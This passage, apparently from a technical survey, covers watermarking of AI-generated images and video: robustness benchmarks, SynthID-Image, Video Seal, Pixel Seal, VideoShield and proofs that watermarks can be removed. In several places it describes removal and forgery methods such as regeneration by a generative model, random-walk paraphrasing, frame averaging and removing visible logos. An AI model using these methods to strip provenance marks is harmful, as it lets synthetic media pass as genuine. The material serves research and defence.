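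Watermarks also tend to survive editing better in larger pictures, because most decoders shrink a picture to between 224 and 512 pixels across before reading it, which averages out damage to single pixels. After JPEG compression at quality 50, the schemes in WARP misread about 20% of bits in 299 × 299 pictures and 7% in 2040 × 1300 ones. Published figures for the same scheme can therefore differ just because researchers tested it on pictures of different sizes.

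### Rotation and cropping

Rotating a 512 × 512 picture by one degree moves the pixels at the middle of each edge by about 4.5 pixels. The watermark is still there, but a detector that checks each position against the key's value for that position now looks in the wrong places. The detector can try many angles, but this takes more computation and makes an unmarked picture more likely to match by chance.

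In WARP, rotating an image by 30° damaged watermarks more than any other ordinary geometric edit, even in schemes that withstood compression, noise and moderate cropping well. Most of the schemes that resisted rotation, such as DWSF and MaskWM, have a built-in way to realign the image before reading the watermark. PixelSeal gained some of this resistance through training alone. SyncSeal, also from 2025, is a separate component that adds realignment to other schemes.

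In theory, Tree-Ring's rings should tolerate rotation, but it scored 38% on rotated images in WAVES, which is consistent with the failed attempt to reproduce its designers' result. It did even worse after cropping, probably because enlarging the cropped image stretches and shifts the noise that the detector recovers.

### Screenshots, prints and photographs of screens

A screenshot stays digital, so taking one usually just rescales and recompresses the image, and perhaps crops it. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) lists screenshots among the changes that Google's watermark should survive. A photograph of a print or screen is harder for a watermark to survive, because perspective, uneven light, blur, colour shifts and camera noise all affect the picture at once.

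StegaStamp and PIMoG simulate this kind of damage during training. StegaStamp trades image fidelity for robustness, and its fidelity is the lowest of the post-hoc schemes in WARP. WAVES and WARP use only digital edits, so neither benchmark measures how often a watermark survives being photographed.

### SynthID-Image

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that marks all of Google's AI-generated pictures. By the time of the paper, the system had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. An encoder adds the mark to the finished picture. A decoder gives a score for whether a mark is present and, as a separate task, reads the payload.

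Their threat model covers attackers who want to remove or forge the mark, including those who try to copy the decoder, extract its secrets or alter the payload as a step towards either goal. How dangerous an attacker is depends on their access, computing power and number of queries. Some can only send queries, while others have the weights, the secret keys, or pairs of the same picture with and without the mark.

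Google aims to make large-scale attacks too expensive for people who can only query the system. Gowal and colleagues think a determined attacker who has the weights is much harder to stop, and they call perfect security impossible. Their main defence is to train on a wide range of edits, which can include deliberately misleading ones. They also make the mark depend on the picture's content, so a mark copied from one picture should not work on another.

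The published tests cover everyday edits, not attacks. They evaluate SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partners, not the one it runs on its own products. SynthID-O carries 136 bits in a 512 × 512 picture. Gowal and colleagues tested it on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of edit, which they chose because anyone with a phone or an ordinary app can make them. They applied each edit once at a random strength and once at its most severe setting.

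One detection threshold had to serve for all 30 edits. They set it so that the false positive rate, averaged over the worst-case edits, was 0.1%. Earlier researchers often set a new threshold for each edit, which flatters the results because a deployed detector doesn't know how someone has edited a picture. The table gives the share of marked pictures that each detector caught:

| Group of edits | SynthID-O, random | SynthID-O, worst case | WAM, worst case | VideoSeal 1.0, worst case | StegaStamp, worst case |
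|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 100% | 84% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Noise | 99.98% | 99.96% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Overlaid text and logos | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.97% | 100% |
| Loss of image quality | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.4% | 99.98% | 100% |
| Geometric | 99.98% | 99.97% | 76% | 52% | 16% |
| Combinations | 99.96% | 98.06% | 56% | 31% | 27% |
| All edits | 99.98% | 99.72% | 83% | 77% | 67% |

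SynthID-O beat every rival in the table on geometric edits and combinations of edits, and did much better on colour edits than WAM, its closest rival overall. StegaStamp was trained to survive being photographed, but that evidently didn't make it robust to geometric edits or combinations. SynthID-O was also the least visible scheme tested, judged by how much each scheme raised the share of pictures in which people reported artefacts. Gowal and colleagues collected 10,000 ratings per scheme, covering both marked and unmarked pictures.

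Google wrote this test itself, and it compiled a thorough list of everyday edits as part of building SynthID-O. SynthID-O had probably trained on most of the edits in the test, while its rivals, which Google ran as published, had not. The results are good evidence that a company can make an invisible mark survive the edits it plans for, but weaker evidence that the mark would survive edits nobody planned for.

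The payload is more fragile than the mark. Under the worst combinations of edits, the decoder read 89.5% of SynthID-O's bits correctly, getting about 14 of the 136 wrong. Gowal and colleagues measured this without error correction, so a deployed system could correct some of these errors by using part of the payload for redundancy. An and colleagues likewise found that attacks do more harm when the detector has to identify one user among a million than one among 100.

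### Setting the threshold

All these SynthID-O figures are for a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is too high for a platform that scans billions of pictures. Many researchers calculate stricter thresholds by assuming that the bits decoded from an unmarked picture behave like fair coin flips. Gowal and colleagues consider that assumption unsafe and compare each picture with a stored set of unmarked ones instead. If $k$ of the $n$ stored pictures score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is

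$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+1}.$$

This test needs no assumption about the bits, but with n unmarked pictures the p-value can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1). To reach one in a million, the operator needs about a million unmarked pictures. A second test compares the picture with stored marked ones, and the detector can withhold a result when the two tests are inconclusive.

Abud and colleagues use the coin-flip formula, which they checked for one scheme, TrustMark, against 100,000 unmarked photographs. The bits were not quite like coin flips, but the detection rates differed only slightly from the calculated ones at false positive rates of 1% and below. This supports their figures for TrustMark, though other decoders may behave differently.

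A strict limit on false positives reduces detection most for schemes with short payloads. Averaged over all attacks in WARP, HiDDeN, a 30-bit scheme from 2018, detected 82% of marked images at a false positive rate of 10%, but only 1% at a rate of one in 100 million. At the stricter rate, all 30 bits have to match, because 29 matches would occur by chance about three times in 100 million. A 256-bit scheme can get about 80 bits wrong and still meet the same limit.

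### When another model redraws the picture

In regeneration, a generative model makes a near copy of a picture. It keeps the main content and fills in the fine detail with what is typical of such pictures. A watermark that is a faint pattern in the pixels is not typical, so the model is unlikely to reproduce it.

A mark in the starting noise affects larger features, such as the layout of the scene, which a faithful copy has to keep. When the detector inverts the copy, it recovers noise that still partly matches the original. A partial match is enough for Gaussian Shading, which decodes the mark by majority vote.

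WAVES measured both the loss of detection and the cost in quality:

| Treatment | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp | Quality loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, one pass | 83% | 52% | 100% | 0.34–0.35 |
| Diffusion model, one pass | 61% | 0.1% | 94% | 0.30–0.33 |
| Diffusion model, four passes | 44% | 0% | 91% | 0.44–0.48 |

When a model redraws the image, Stable Signature behaves like a pixel-level mark. Its signal comes from the generator's own decoder, so a different decoder produces the new picture without it. StegaStamp also marks pixels, but it outlasted Tree-Ring, which marks the starting noise. StegaStamp's changes are strong enough for people to notice, and the redrawing model reproduces some of them as part of the picture. Marking the starting noise is therefore an advantage mainly over faint pixel marks, to which a theorem on removal by regeneration also applies.

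Attacks that use newer image generators do more damage. In WARP, attacks using FLUX, one such generator, brought detection close to zero for the great majority of post-hoc schemes. Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, a 2025 scheme that also marks the starting noise, survived much better. Larger pictures gave little protection. Random guessing would misread 50% of bits, and post-hoc decoders, averaged over all the regeneration attacks, misread 37% in the smallest pictures and 31% in the largest.

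The loss of quality depends on how it is measured. Pictures redrawn with FLUX scored at or near the top on measures that judge a picture by itself, and sometimes looked better than the watermarked originals. Measures that compare the copy with the original showed a large change. That change may not matter to someone who wants a convincing fake scene, but it will matter to someone who needs a particular face or a line of small print to stay exact.

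Gowal and colleagues say that they made SynthID-Image robust to weak regeneration models, such as autoencoders, but they give no detection rates for this.

An image can also pick up a second watermark, for instance when it passes through two services. In WARP, most post-hoc marks survived fairly well when a mark from a different scheme was added. A second mark from the same scheme usually erased the first, unless the scheme used a key and the two keys differed. Marks made during generation were almost unaffected.

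### The NeurIPS removal contest

WAVES tested attacks that used little or no knowledge of the watermarking scheme. In 2024, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted "Erasing the Invisible", a contest to find better attacks. According to Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025), in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge*, contestants had to remove the watermarks while preserving image quality. The organisers scored removal by the detection rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and quality by the same eight measures as WAVES. The "black-box" and "beige-box" tracks differed in how much contestants knew about the watermark. Contestants could check their results on the leaderboard up to five times a day.

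*Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (Serzhenko, Khaertdinova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fifth-placed team, among 65 contest participants, removed the watermark from all 150 test images with a quality loss of 0.130. If the contest used the WAVES scale, that loss is close to the mildest tenth of the attacks in WAVES. The team's method targets StegaStamp, the scheme that had withstood regeneration best in the earlier benchmark. A scheme that scores well against general-purpose attacks may therefore still fail against people who study it and get feedback from its detector.

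WARP supports this conclusion with newer schemes. Purpose-built removal programs damaged the watermarks most for a given change in the picture, and after the most efficient program was applied, nearly every scheme tested did no better than guessing. The clear exception was DCT-CAISS, a keyed spread-spectrum mark that doesn't use a neural network. It misread only about 35% of its bits, even when the program had changed the picture far more than was needed to defeat the other schemes.

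### Was SynthID reverse-engineered in 2026?

In 2026 a software developer who goes by Aloshdenny claimed to have worked out how SynthID marks pictures, and to be able to remove the mark or add it to other images. In the Verge article *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, Weatherbed answered, "Kind of, but not really." The developer had no special access. According to *Developer claims Google SynthID watermark can be copied or weakened*, Aloshdenny generated about 200 pictures with Gemini and looked for a pattern they shared.

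Google denied to The Verge that the tool could "systematically" remove the watermarks. The tool's developer, Aloshdenny, also claimed less than the headlines did, saying in *Google's AI watermark system cracked* that the best result was to keep the decoder from detecting the mark, without deleting it.

That difference hardly matters to anyone who relies on the detector, because they can't use a mark that the decoder can't find. Google denies only that the tool works "systematically", which doesn't rule out such failures. To settle the dispute, someone would have to run the tool on a fixed set of pictures, check the results with Google's detector and report both the removal rate and the loss of quality.

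The claim of a shared pattern is partly plausible. SynthID's mark is supposed to vary with the content, which should limit what an outsider can learn by comparing pictures. But Gowal and colleagues had already warned that very simple or predictable pictures could help an attacker, and suggested leaving nearly uniform ones unmarked. Google can update its decoder to resist a new attack, but pictures already in circulation keep the old encoder's mark.

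## What changes when the content is video?

A ten-second clip at 30 frames per second has 300 frames, usually with a soundtrack. A watermark can spread over all the frames, so each one needs to carry only a little of the evidence. But nearly every video is heavily compressed, and editors cut and splice it, drop frames and change its speed. The mark also has to stay invisible in motion, and a detector may have to check hours of material.

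### Adding up the evidence from many frames

Suppose a marked frame scores, on average, one standard deviation above an unmarked one. A detector can learn almost nothing from a single frame, because about one unmarked frame in six scores that high. Over 300 frames, the signal adds up to 300 single-frame standard deviations, while independent errors grow only to √300 ≈ 17.3, so the pooled score is 300/17.3, or about 17 standard deviations above the unmarked average.

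Errors in neighbouring frames are seldom independent. In a still shot, the picture interferes with the mark in much the same way in every frame. If the errors of any two frames have correlation ρ, the pooled score for $n$ frames is

$$z = \sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}.$$

For 300 frames, this gives 8.7 when ρ = 0.01 and 3.1 when ρ = 0.1. When ρ = 0.1, even an endless video would score no higher than 3.2. In real videos, correlations fade between distant frames, so longer clips and scene changes do help. In *Video Seal*, Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues (2024) found that their decoder read more bits correctly as it examined more frames.

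The detector can combine frames by averaging the decoder's raw outputs for each bit, taking a majority vote on each bit, or judging each frame separately and counting the positives. *VideoMarkBench* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared seven such rules and found that combining the raw outputs generally worked best. Medians were more robust than means, because an attacker who controls a few frames can give them extreme values that distort the mean.

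### What compression removes

Video codecs, the programs that compress video, store only some frames whole. For the others, a codec records how blocks of the picture have moved relative to a neighbouring frame and stores the remaining difference, coarsely rounded. Suppose it rounds differences to multiples of 8, and the mark raises a coefficient by 2 in one frame and lowers it by 1 in the next. The difference of 3 rounds to zero, so the second frame ends up with the first frame's mark instead of its own. A mark that changes with every frame therefore either disappears or forces the codec to store more data.

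Meta watermarks videos on its platforms to identify AI-generated clips and to establish who posted a video first. According to Meta's *Video invisible watermarking at scale* (2025), the first version of the watermark increased the data needed for a given picture quality by about 20%. Engineers reduced the increase by selecting which frames to mark.

*COVER* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a mark designed to survive codecs. The software converts a video into a latent, adds the payload there and decodes the result into frames. A latent mainly describes the larger structures that codecs preserve. To read the payload, the software converts the received video into a latent again. Cao and colleagues tested the scheme on 500 AI-generated clips, each with 16 frames of 256 × 256 pixels, using four real codecs at three strengths each. Bit accuracy, the share of payload bits read correctly,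 averaged 93.7%, where guessing would give 50%. At the worst setting it fell to 73.7%, compared with 68.9% for the strongest earlier method. They did not test cropping or deliberate removal.

### Marking every frame as an image

The simplest design watermarks each frame of a video as a separate image. Google uses this design for Veo, its video generator, and Google DeepMind said in 2024 that the mark is in the pixels of every frame. If someone drops frames, reorders them or changes the speed, each remaining frame still has its own mark. Google DeepMind says the mark should survive edits such as cropping, filters, frame-rate changes and lossy compression, but gives no detection rates for video.

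*Video Signature* (2025) also marks every frame and takes a majority vote. On clips generated from a still picture, its decoder read 99.9% of the bits correctly after every kind of temporal edit tested. Frame-by-frame marking also suits live video. The survey *Digital Watermarking of video streams* (2019) points out that in real-time communication the embedder does not yet have the later frames.

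The main drawbacks are computing time and flicker. An encoder that treats each frame separately may produce a slightly different pattern each time, so a pattern that nobody would notice in a still can shimmer when the video plays.

### Video Seal and Pixel Seal

Video Seal, an open scheme from Meta, saves computing time by calculating a pattern for only one frame in four:

1. The software shrinks every fourth frame to 256 × 256 pixels.
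2. An embedder network computes a faint pattern for that frame, which carries 96 bits.
3. The software enlarges the pattern to the video's full size and adds it to that frame and the next three.
4. To read the message, an extractor network estimates the bits in each frame, and the software averages the estimates.

Leaving the three frames in between unmarked would take even less computation, but the mark would then flicker, and most of the frames that the extractor reads would contain no watermark. The copied pattern may not fit later frames, however, since objects may have moved by the fourth. When Fernandez and colleagues adapted the image scheme TrustMark in the same way, it left shadowy traces around moving objects. Video Seal's artefacts could also annoy viewers even when standard quality scores were very high. Meta had the same difficulty with its deployed system and relied on people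 to inspect the videos.

Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Seal*, share less between frames. Their network averages its broad analysis of four neighbouring frames but computes the fine detail of the pattern for each one. This makes embedding 1.7 times as fast as marking every frame separately, with almost no change in accuracy. They compared four schemes on the first three seconds of 96 ordinary videos and measured bit accuracy, averaged over several edits of each kind:

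| Scheme | Payload | Unedited | Compression | Geometric edits, such as cropping | Compression, cropping and brightness together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN (2019) | 32 bits | 97% | 82% | 60% | 56% |
| Video Seal, first version | 96 bits | 99% | 81% | 83% | 64% |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 256 bits | 100% | 87% | 87% | 59% |
| Pixel Seal | 256 bits | 100% | 86% | 98% | 68% |

Fernandez and colleagues had measured 85%, 85% and 73% for the first version after the same three types of edit. The results probably differ because they used a different mix of edits.

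An accuracy of 68% is too low to read a user's identity without a lot of error correction, but it can be enough to detect the mark. If the bits decoded from unmarked videos behave like fair coin flips, fewer than one unmarked video in 100 million would match at least 174 of 256 bits, or 68%. The first Video Seal's 64% is much weaker evidence, because about one unmarked video in 200 would match at least 61 of its 96 bits. These accuracies are averages, and individual results must vary widely, because the p-values that Souček and colleagues report for Pixel Seal are on average far smaller than they would be if every video decoded at 68%. Some edited videos probably decode almost perfectly and others hardly at all.

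In a later independent comparison, *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) also favoured Pixel Seal, which offered the best balance for video among the openly available schemes they tested. They also found that a watermark's decoded bits could differ between two common types of processor, because software converted colours slightly differently on each.

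Reading the watermark in a long video takes time even with a small network. Video Seal's extractor took 0.69 seconds per second of video on ordinary processors, which works out to about 41 minutes for an hour of video. With a graphics processor it took 0.11 seconds, or about 7 minutes for an hour. These times don't include loading the file. Checking only some of the frames is faster but provides less evidence.

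### Marks in a video generator's starting noise

*VideoShield* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends Gaussian Shading from images to video. Both schemes hide bits in the signs of the starting noise. A 16-frame clip from ModelScope, an open text-to-video model, starts from 65,536 random numbers, enough for 128 copies of each of 512 message bits. Encryption, inversion and majority voting work as they do for images.

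Hu and colleagues tested 200 clips from ModelScope and 200 from Stable Video Diffusion, which animates a still picture. The decoder read at least 99.9% of the bits in unedited clips. Over a range of distortions, it averaged 98.3% for ModelScope and 95.5% for Stable Video Diffusion.

The encrypted signs differ from frame to frame, so they also show where each frame belongs. The detector compares a frame's recovered signs with the expected signs for every position in the original clip and picks the best match. If the best match is 55% or lower, it treats the frame as an insertion. In ModelScope each frame has 4,096 signs, so a match above 55% with the wrong frame would be more than six standard deviations from chance if the signs were independent. After Hu and colleagues swapped, inserted or dropped frames, the detector correctly placed every ModelScope frame and about 94% of Stable Video Diffusion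 frames.

Newer generators make this harder because their encoders compress time as well as space. HunyuanVideo, for example, encodes four neighbouring frames as one step of the latent. If someone deletes the second frame, the encoder groups frames 1, 3, 4 and 5 instead of 1 to 4, and every later group is wrong too. *SIGMark* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by giving each group its own key from a set shared by all videos. Its detector first splits the video wherever the motion is discontinuous. Within each piece, it tries different starting frames until two successive groups match two successive keys, then regroups the frames and decodes the message.

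They compared SIGMark with VideoShield and with VideoMark, a 2025 scheme that uses pseudorandom codes, on 65-frame HunyuanVideo clips made from still pictures. The figures are bit accuracy:

| Test | Payload | VideoShield | VideoMark | SIGMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 512 bits | 100% | 85% | 98% |
| MPEG compression | 512 bits | 99% | 63% | 84% |
| Unedited | 8,192 bits | 99% | 71% | 91% |
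| 30 frames dropped | 8,192 bits | 89% | 52% | 81% |
| 30 frames inserted | 8,192 bits | 84% | 51% | 87% |
| 30 frames clipped out | 8,192 bits | 83% | 51% | 85% |

SIGMark is slightly more accurate after insertion and clipping, but VideoShield is more accurate in the other tests, especially after compression. SIGMark's larger advantage is that it needs only its shared keys to check a suspect clip. VideoShield has to compare the clip with the stored record of every video the service has generated, so each check takes longer as the service grows.

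Both schemes still need inversion, which is slow. Jiang and colleagues measured about 11 seconds per clip for VideoShield and 0.05 seconds for Video Seal, on clips of 14 to 150 frames. In the same tests, VideoShield scored very poorly on similarity to unmarked video, but that score means little because the scheme leads the generator to make a different video. Zhu and colleagues compared text-to-video clips on a general quality measure. Unmarked clips scored 0.490, while marked clips scored 0.497 with VideoShield, 0.506 with SIGMark and 0.424 with an older method that marks finished videos.

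Researchers have tested these schemes on different clips and edits, so results are hard to compare across papers. The survey *Diffusion-Generated Image Watermarking* (2026) recommends that every video evaluation include frame insertion, deletion, exchange and misalignment. Deliberate attacks do more damage. Jiang and colleagues found near-zero error rates on unedited videos, but attackers with full access to the detector could remove and forge marks. Attackers who could only query the detector could still remove marks after enough attempts, though forging them was much harder.

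### Finding a marked passage, and checking the sound

Suppose someone splices a ten-second marked clip into an hour of ordinary footage. The file has 108,000 frames, and their combined noise is √108,000 ≈ 329 in the units of the earlier example. The clip's signal of 300 is less than one standard deviation of that noise, so the detector has to test the file one stretch at a time, as it does for a marked passage in a long essay. A ten-second window that covers the clip recovers the full score of 17, but sliding the window along the file takes about 108,000 overlapping tests. Keeping the false positive rate for the whole file at one in a million requires raising the threshold from about 4.75 to at most 6.7, which is still well below the clip's score.

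The soundtrack needs its own watermark because an editor can replace the sound without touching the picture. Rijo reports that Google's system checks the two separately, so Gemini can find a mark in the audio between 10 and 20 seconds and none in the visuals. That result would equally fit genuine footage with a synthetic voice-over or an AI-generated clip that has lost its visual mark. In *Productionizing Audio Watermarking for Short-Form Video*, Lumpert (2025) studied how repeated encoding and added music affect detection, and tried marking only the passages with speech to make the mark harder to hear.

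### Tracing leaks, and what several copies reveal

Film studios and streaming services used video watermarks against piracy long before AI-generated video. A distributor can give each cinema, reviewer or subscriber a copy with a different payload, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its recipient. One method is to prepare two marked versions of every segment, A and B, and send each subscriber a different sequence of them. Twenty segments give 2²⁰ possible sequences, enough for about a million subscribers.

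Collusion defeats this simple code. Two subscribers who compare their copies will find differences in about ten of the twenty segments. They can use either version of each, so they can make 1,024 different sequences. If the service has assigned every sequence, all but two belong to innocent people. Designers therefore use many more segments and choose the sequences so that a mixture still resembles its sources more than anyone else's copy. In the best codes, the number of segments grows with the square of the number of colluders, so tracing ten people takes about 25 times as many segments as tracing two.

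Subscribers can also collude by averaging their copies of a film. If five people do this and each copy has a different faint pattern, each pattern keeps a fifth of its strength. A score of 17 then falls to about 3.5, which is too low to justify accusing one subscriber out of a million.

A single video can provide similar material. An attacker can weaken a mark that changes from frame to frame by averaging neighbouring frames while the scene stays still. If the mark stays the same while the scenes change, averaging reveals it. In the earlier spread-spectrum example, the mark had strength 0.5 and the picture's variation had a standard deviation of 10. Averaging 300 unrelated frames reduces that standard deviation to about 0.6 and leaves the mark at 0.5, so an attacker can guess the mark's sign correctly at about 80% of positions. A safer design makes the mark depend on the picture, so that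 similar frames get similar marks and different scenes get different ones.

### Visible marks on generated video

Viewers can recognize a visible logo without a detector. OpenAI put a moving logo on videos from Sora 2, the generator and video-sharing app it launched in September 2025. Within days, websites offered free tools that removed it. A moving logo is hard to crop out, but its movement also reveals the background it had covered, which helps software replace the logo in other frames.

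OpenAI later withdrew Sora, which has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* describes the closure of both the model and the app as part of a wider cut to projects that used a lot of computing power.

In August 2026, Google began letting users turn off the visible marks on its AI content while keeping the invisible SynthID mark (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). Gizchina's *Google Finally Lets You Remove Gemini's Visible AI Watermark* (2026) adds that the change covers images, videos and music, and that the C2PA metadata also stays. Someone who sees one of these videos without the logo now has to run a check to learn that it came from Google's AI.

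## Can a watermark be made proof against removal and forgery?

The schemes described so far were designed to withstand particular edits, and most fail against some other edit. Better designs may fix some of these weaknesses. Several researchers have tried to prove what any design could achieve. Their theorems cover removal more fully than forgery, in which an attacker tries to make the detector find a mark in something the provider never produced.

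### The random-walk argument

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) distinguish weak watermarks from strong ones. A weak watermark resists only a specified set of changes, such as edits to a limited share of the words. No attacker with limited computing power can remove a strong watermark without making the content noticeably worse. Zhang and colleagues prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions.

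They begin with what the attacker wants. A student with a marked essay doesn't need a paraphrase of it, because any unmarked essay that would earn the same grade will do. They therefore use a quality function $Q(x, y)$, which gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score between 0 and 1, and they assume that:

- the attacker can judge quality, at least up to the standard of the marked model's own output;
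- the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a series of such changes can lead from any good response to any other.

The attacker makes a random change to the marked response, keeps it if the quality is no lower than at the start, and otherwise tries again. Repeating this produces a random walk among good responses. After enough steps, the end of the walk hardly depends on its beginning, much as a well-shuffled pack of cards no longer reflects its original order. The attacker never used the key, so the final response has almost no connection with the key either. The detector should then report a mark only about as often as it does for any unmarked content, which is its false positive rate, $\varepsilon_{\text{pos}}$. If $\varepsilon_{\text{dist}}$ measures how much the end still depends on the beginning, the walk removes the mark with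 probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon_{\text{pos}})(1-\varepsilon_{\text{dist}}).$$

The attack works even if the detector is secret and the attacker doesn't know which scheme the provider uses. The theorem guarantees only about half this success rate, because it assumes connecting paths only among responses of at least median quality. The watermarked response that the attacker starts from may be below the median. If connecting paths also exist among lower-quality responses, the success rate approaches $1-\varepsilon_{\text{pos}}$.

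Suppose each accepted change to the earlier 200-token passage, which had z = 5.7, replaces one randomly chosen token. After 200 accepted changes, about 37% of the original tokens remain. If the green list is chosen using a hash of the one preceding token, z falls to about 0.8. If half the proposed changes pass the quality check, the attacker needs about 400 proposals.

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on 200-token news articles from Llama 2 7B. A weaker language model, T5-XL, rewrote short stretches of text, while a model trained on human preferences rejected changes that lowered the quality, with a final check by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 then compared the results with the marked originals on a scale from −1 (strongly prefers the original) to +1 (strongly prefers the attacked text):

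| Scheme | Average z-score before | Average z-score after | GPT-4's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.09 |
| One fixed green list | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.08 |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.07 |

T5-XL could not have written these articles itself. GPT-4 rated the marked model's articles much better than ones T5-XL wrote alone in all 40 comparisons. The attacker therefore got text nearly as good as the marked model's with the help of a much weaker model.

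The average scores stayed above zero, so the walks had not run long enough to remove all evidence of the watermark. A detector that pooled ten independent green-list texts from one source, each scoring 1.6, would get a combined z of about 5. Someone who posts hundreds of articles from one account therefore needs longer walks to avoid detection than a student who hands in one essay.

### How far the assumptions hold

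Zhang and colleagues argue that judging a response is usually easier than writing one, and that the attacker can even use the watermarked model as the judge. In the blog post *Watermarking in the Sand*, Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) add that the provider can't prevent this by watermarking the judge's answers, since a yes or a single number is too short to carry a watermark. But judges miss some errors. Hundreds of small changes to a medical summary could alter a dose without making the text read any worse. The assumption that judging is easier than writing is therefore safer for a school essay than for work in which one wrong detail matters.

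The attacker also needs more than one good response. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format. Only one answer is correct, so the attacker can't change it, but the provider can't watermark it either. The attack is harder when there are many good responses but no small steps between them. Renaming a function in one place, for instance, breaks a program until the function is renamed everywhere else, so the attacker has to make larger changes at each step. The theorem also puts no practical limit on the length of the walk, which could be very long for some kinds of content.

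The walk preserves quality but not meaning, so it suits a student but not someone who needs a particular argument or a picture of a particular scene. Yossef and colleagues argue that marks on meaning should be hard to remove for a similar reason. An attacker who sees only the output can't tell which details the prompt required and which the model chose, so changing them may damage the intended meaning. This argument is good for an attacker who finds a marked picture online, but weaker for the person who wrote the prompt, who knows which details don't matter.

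Zhang and colleagues expect better models to help attackers more than defenders. In a thought experiment, a user asks for a good essay that also meets an arbitrary numerical condition, one so strict that only about one possible good essay meets it. A model that could comply would have no choices left to use for embedding a watermark. The models of November 2023 couldn't evaluate even simple conditions of this kind.

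Weak watermarks remain possible. Zhang and colleagues suggest using them to keep AI text out of training data, to trace content that people copy without much editing, and to make cheating less convenient. Edelman and colleagues describe their attack as a proof of concept that is neither perfect nor very efficient, so a watermark can still deter people who won't go to the trouble of running it.

### Regenerating the same picture

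A random walk can end at a very different picture, but the attacker studied in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) wants to keep the same picture. The attacker converts it into another representation, such as a latent, adds random noise to that representation, and has a generative model or a denoising program reconstruct the picture.

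Let Δ be the distance between the marked and unmarked pictures, calculated as the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. Let $L$ be the factor by which the conversion stretches or shrinks this distance, and σ the standard deviation of the noise added to each number. Zhao and colleagues prove that after the attack every possible detector satisfies

$$\text{TPR} \le 1-\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\text{FPR})-\frac{L\Delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

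where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this means:

| Size of the mark relative to the noise, $L\Delta/\sigma$ | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 5 | 97% |

The noise gives the marked and unmarked pictures each a range of possible noisy versions. When the two ranges overlap almost completely, nobody can reliably tell which picture a noisy version came from. The reconstruction can't restore the difference, because it starts from the noisy version. The bound holds even for a detector that has both the key and the unmarked original. Zhao and colleagues also prove that a program that can restore a noisy unmarked picture will restore the marked one almost as well.

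This guarantee can require a lot of noise. The earlier spread-spectrum mark changed 10,000 coefficients by 0.5 each, so Δ = 0.5 × √10,000 = 50. If $L$ is 1, lowering the ratio to 1 takes noise with a standard deviation of 50 in every coefficient, five times the picture's own variation. Most of the reconstructed picture would then have to be made up. In practice, attackers need much less noise, because real detectors don't have the original and because a conversion that discards faint patterns makes $L$ smaller. Zhao and colleagues' experiments are better evidence about ordinary attacks than the theorem is. In them, regeneration removed three faint post-hoc marks from more than 99% of pictures, at a detection threshold set for a false positive rate of about 1%.

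The theorem is useful only for marks that change the pixels slightly. StegaStamp makes larger changes, and removing its mark took much more noise. An image marked through its starting noise has no nearly identical unmarked version, so Δ is too large for the bound to guarantee much. Zhao and colleagues recommend developing such marks for this reason, although the WAVES benchmark found that some of them survive regeneration less well than StegaStamp.

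### What pseudorandom codes guarantee

A designer can prove that a watermark survives if the proof limits what the attacker may change. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) introduced the codes that Gunn and colleagues later used for images. As in the image scheme, the key is a list of hidden relations, and the detector counts how many still hold. In the simplest version, each relation requires the bits at $t$ positions in a string to add up to an even number. For each response, the software draws a new random string that satisfies the relations, then flips a small share of its bits. The model uses this string in place of ordinary random numbers, so each bit influences one choice in the text, and the detector can approximately recover the bits from those choices.

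The strings look random without the key, provided that a standard problem in cryptography, learning parity with noise, is as hard as researchers believe. The problem amounts to solving a large set of equations when some of the answers are wrong.

If a share $p$ of the recovered bits is wrong, each relation still holds with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{(1-2p)^t}{2}.$$

With three positions per relation and 30% of the bits wrong, as in the earlier image example, the detector needs about 6,000 independent relations to reach a score of 5 standard deviations. With ten positions per relation, it would need more than two billion. But an attacker can more easily find short relations by trying every combination of positions. Christ and Gunn therefore let $t$, the number of positions per relation, grow in proportion to the logarithm of the string's length.

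If the text is long enough, the watermark provably survives random substitution of any fixed share of the bits below one half. A version for text with few repeated words also survives random deletion of any fixed share below 100%. The watermark survives cropping if enough high-entropy text is left. The text has to be unpredictable because the code can't affect a token that the model was certain to write, so that token may count as an error even before anyone edits the text.

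A human editor doesn't change words at random. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) proves that Christ and Gunn's codes also withstand errors that an attacker chooses after seeing earlier code strings, as long as the share of errors stays within the limit the codes tolerate. A thorough paraphrase can still exceed that limit. It also reorders and merges sentences, while these guarantees cover only substitutions.

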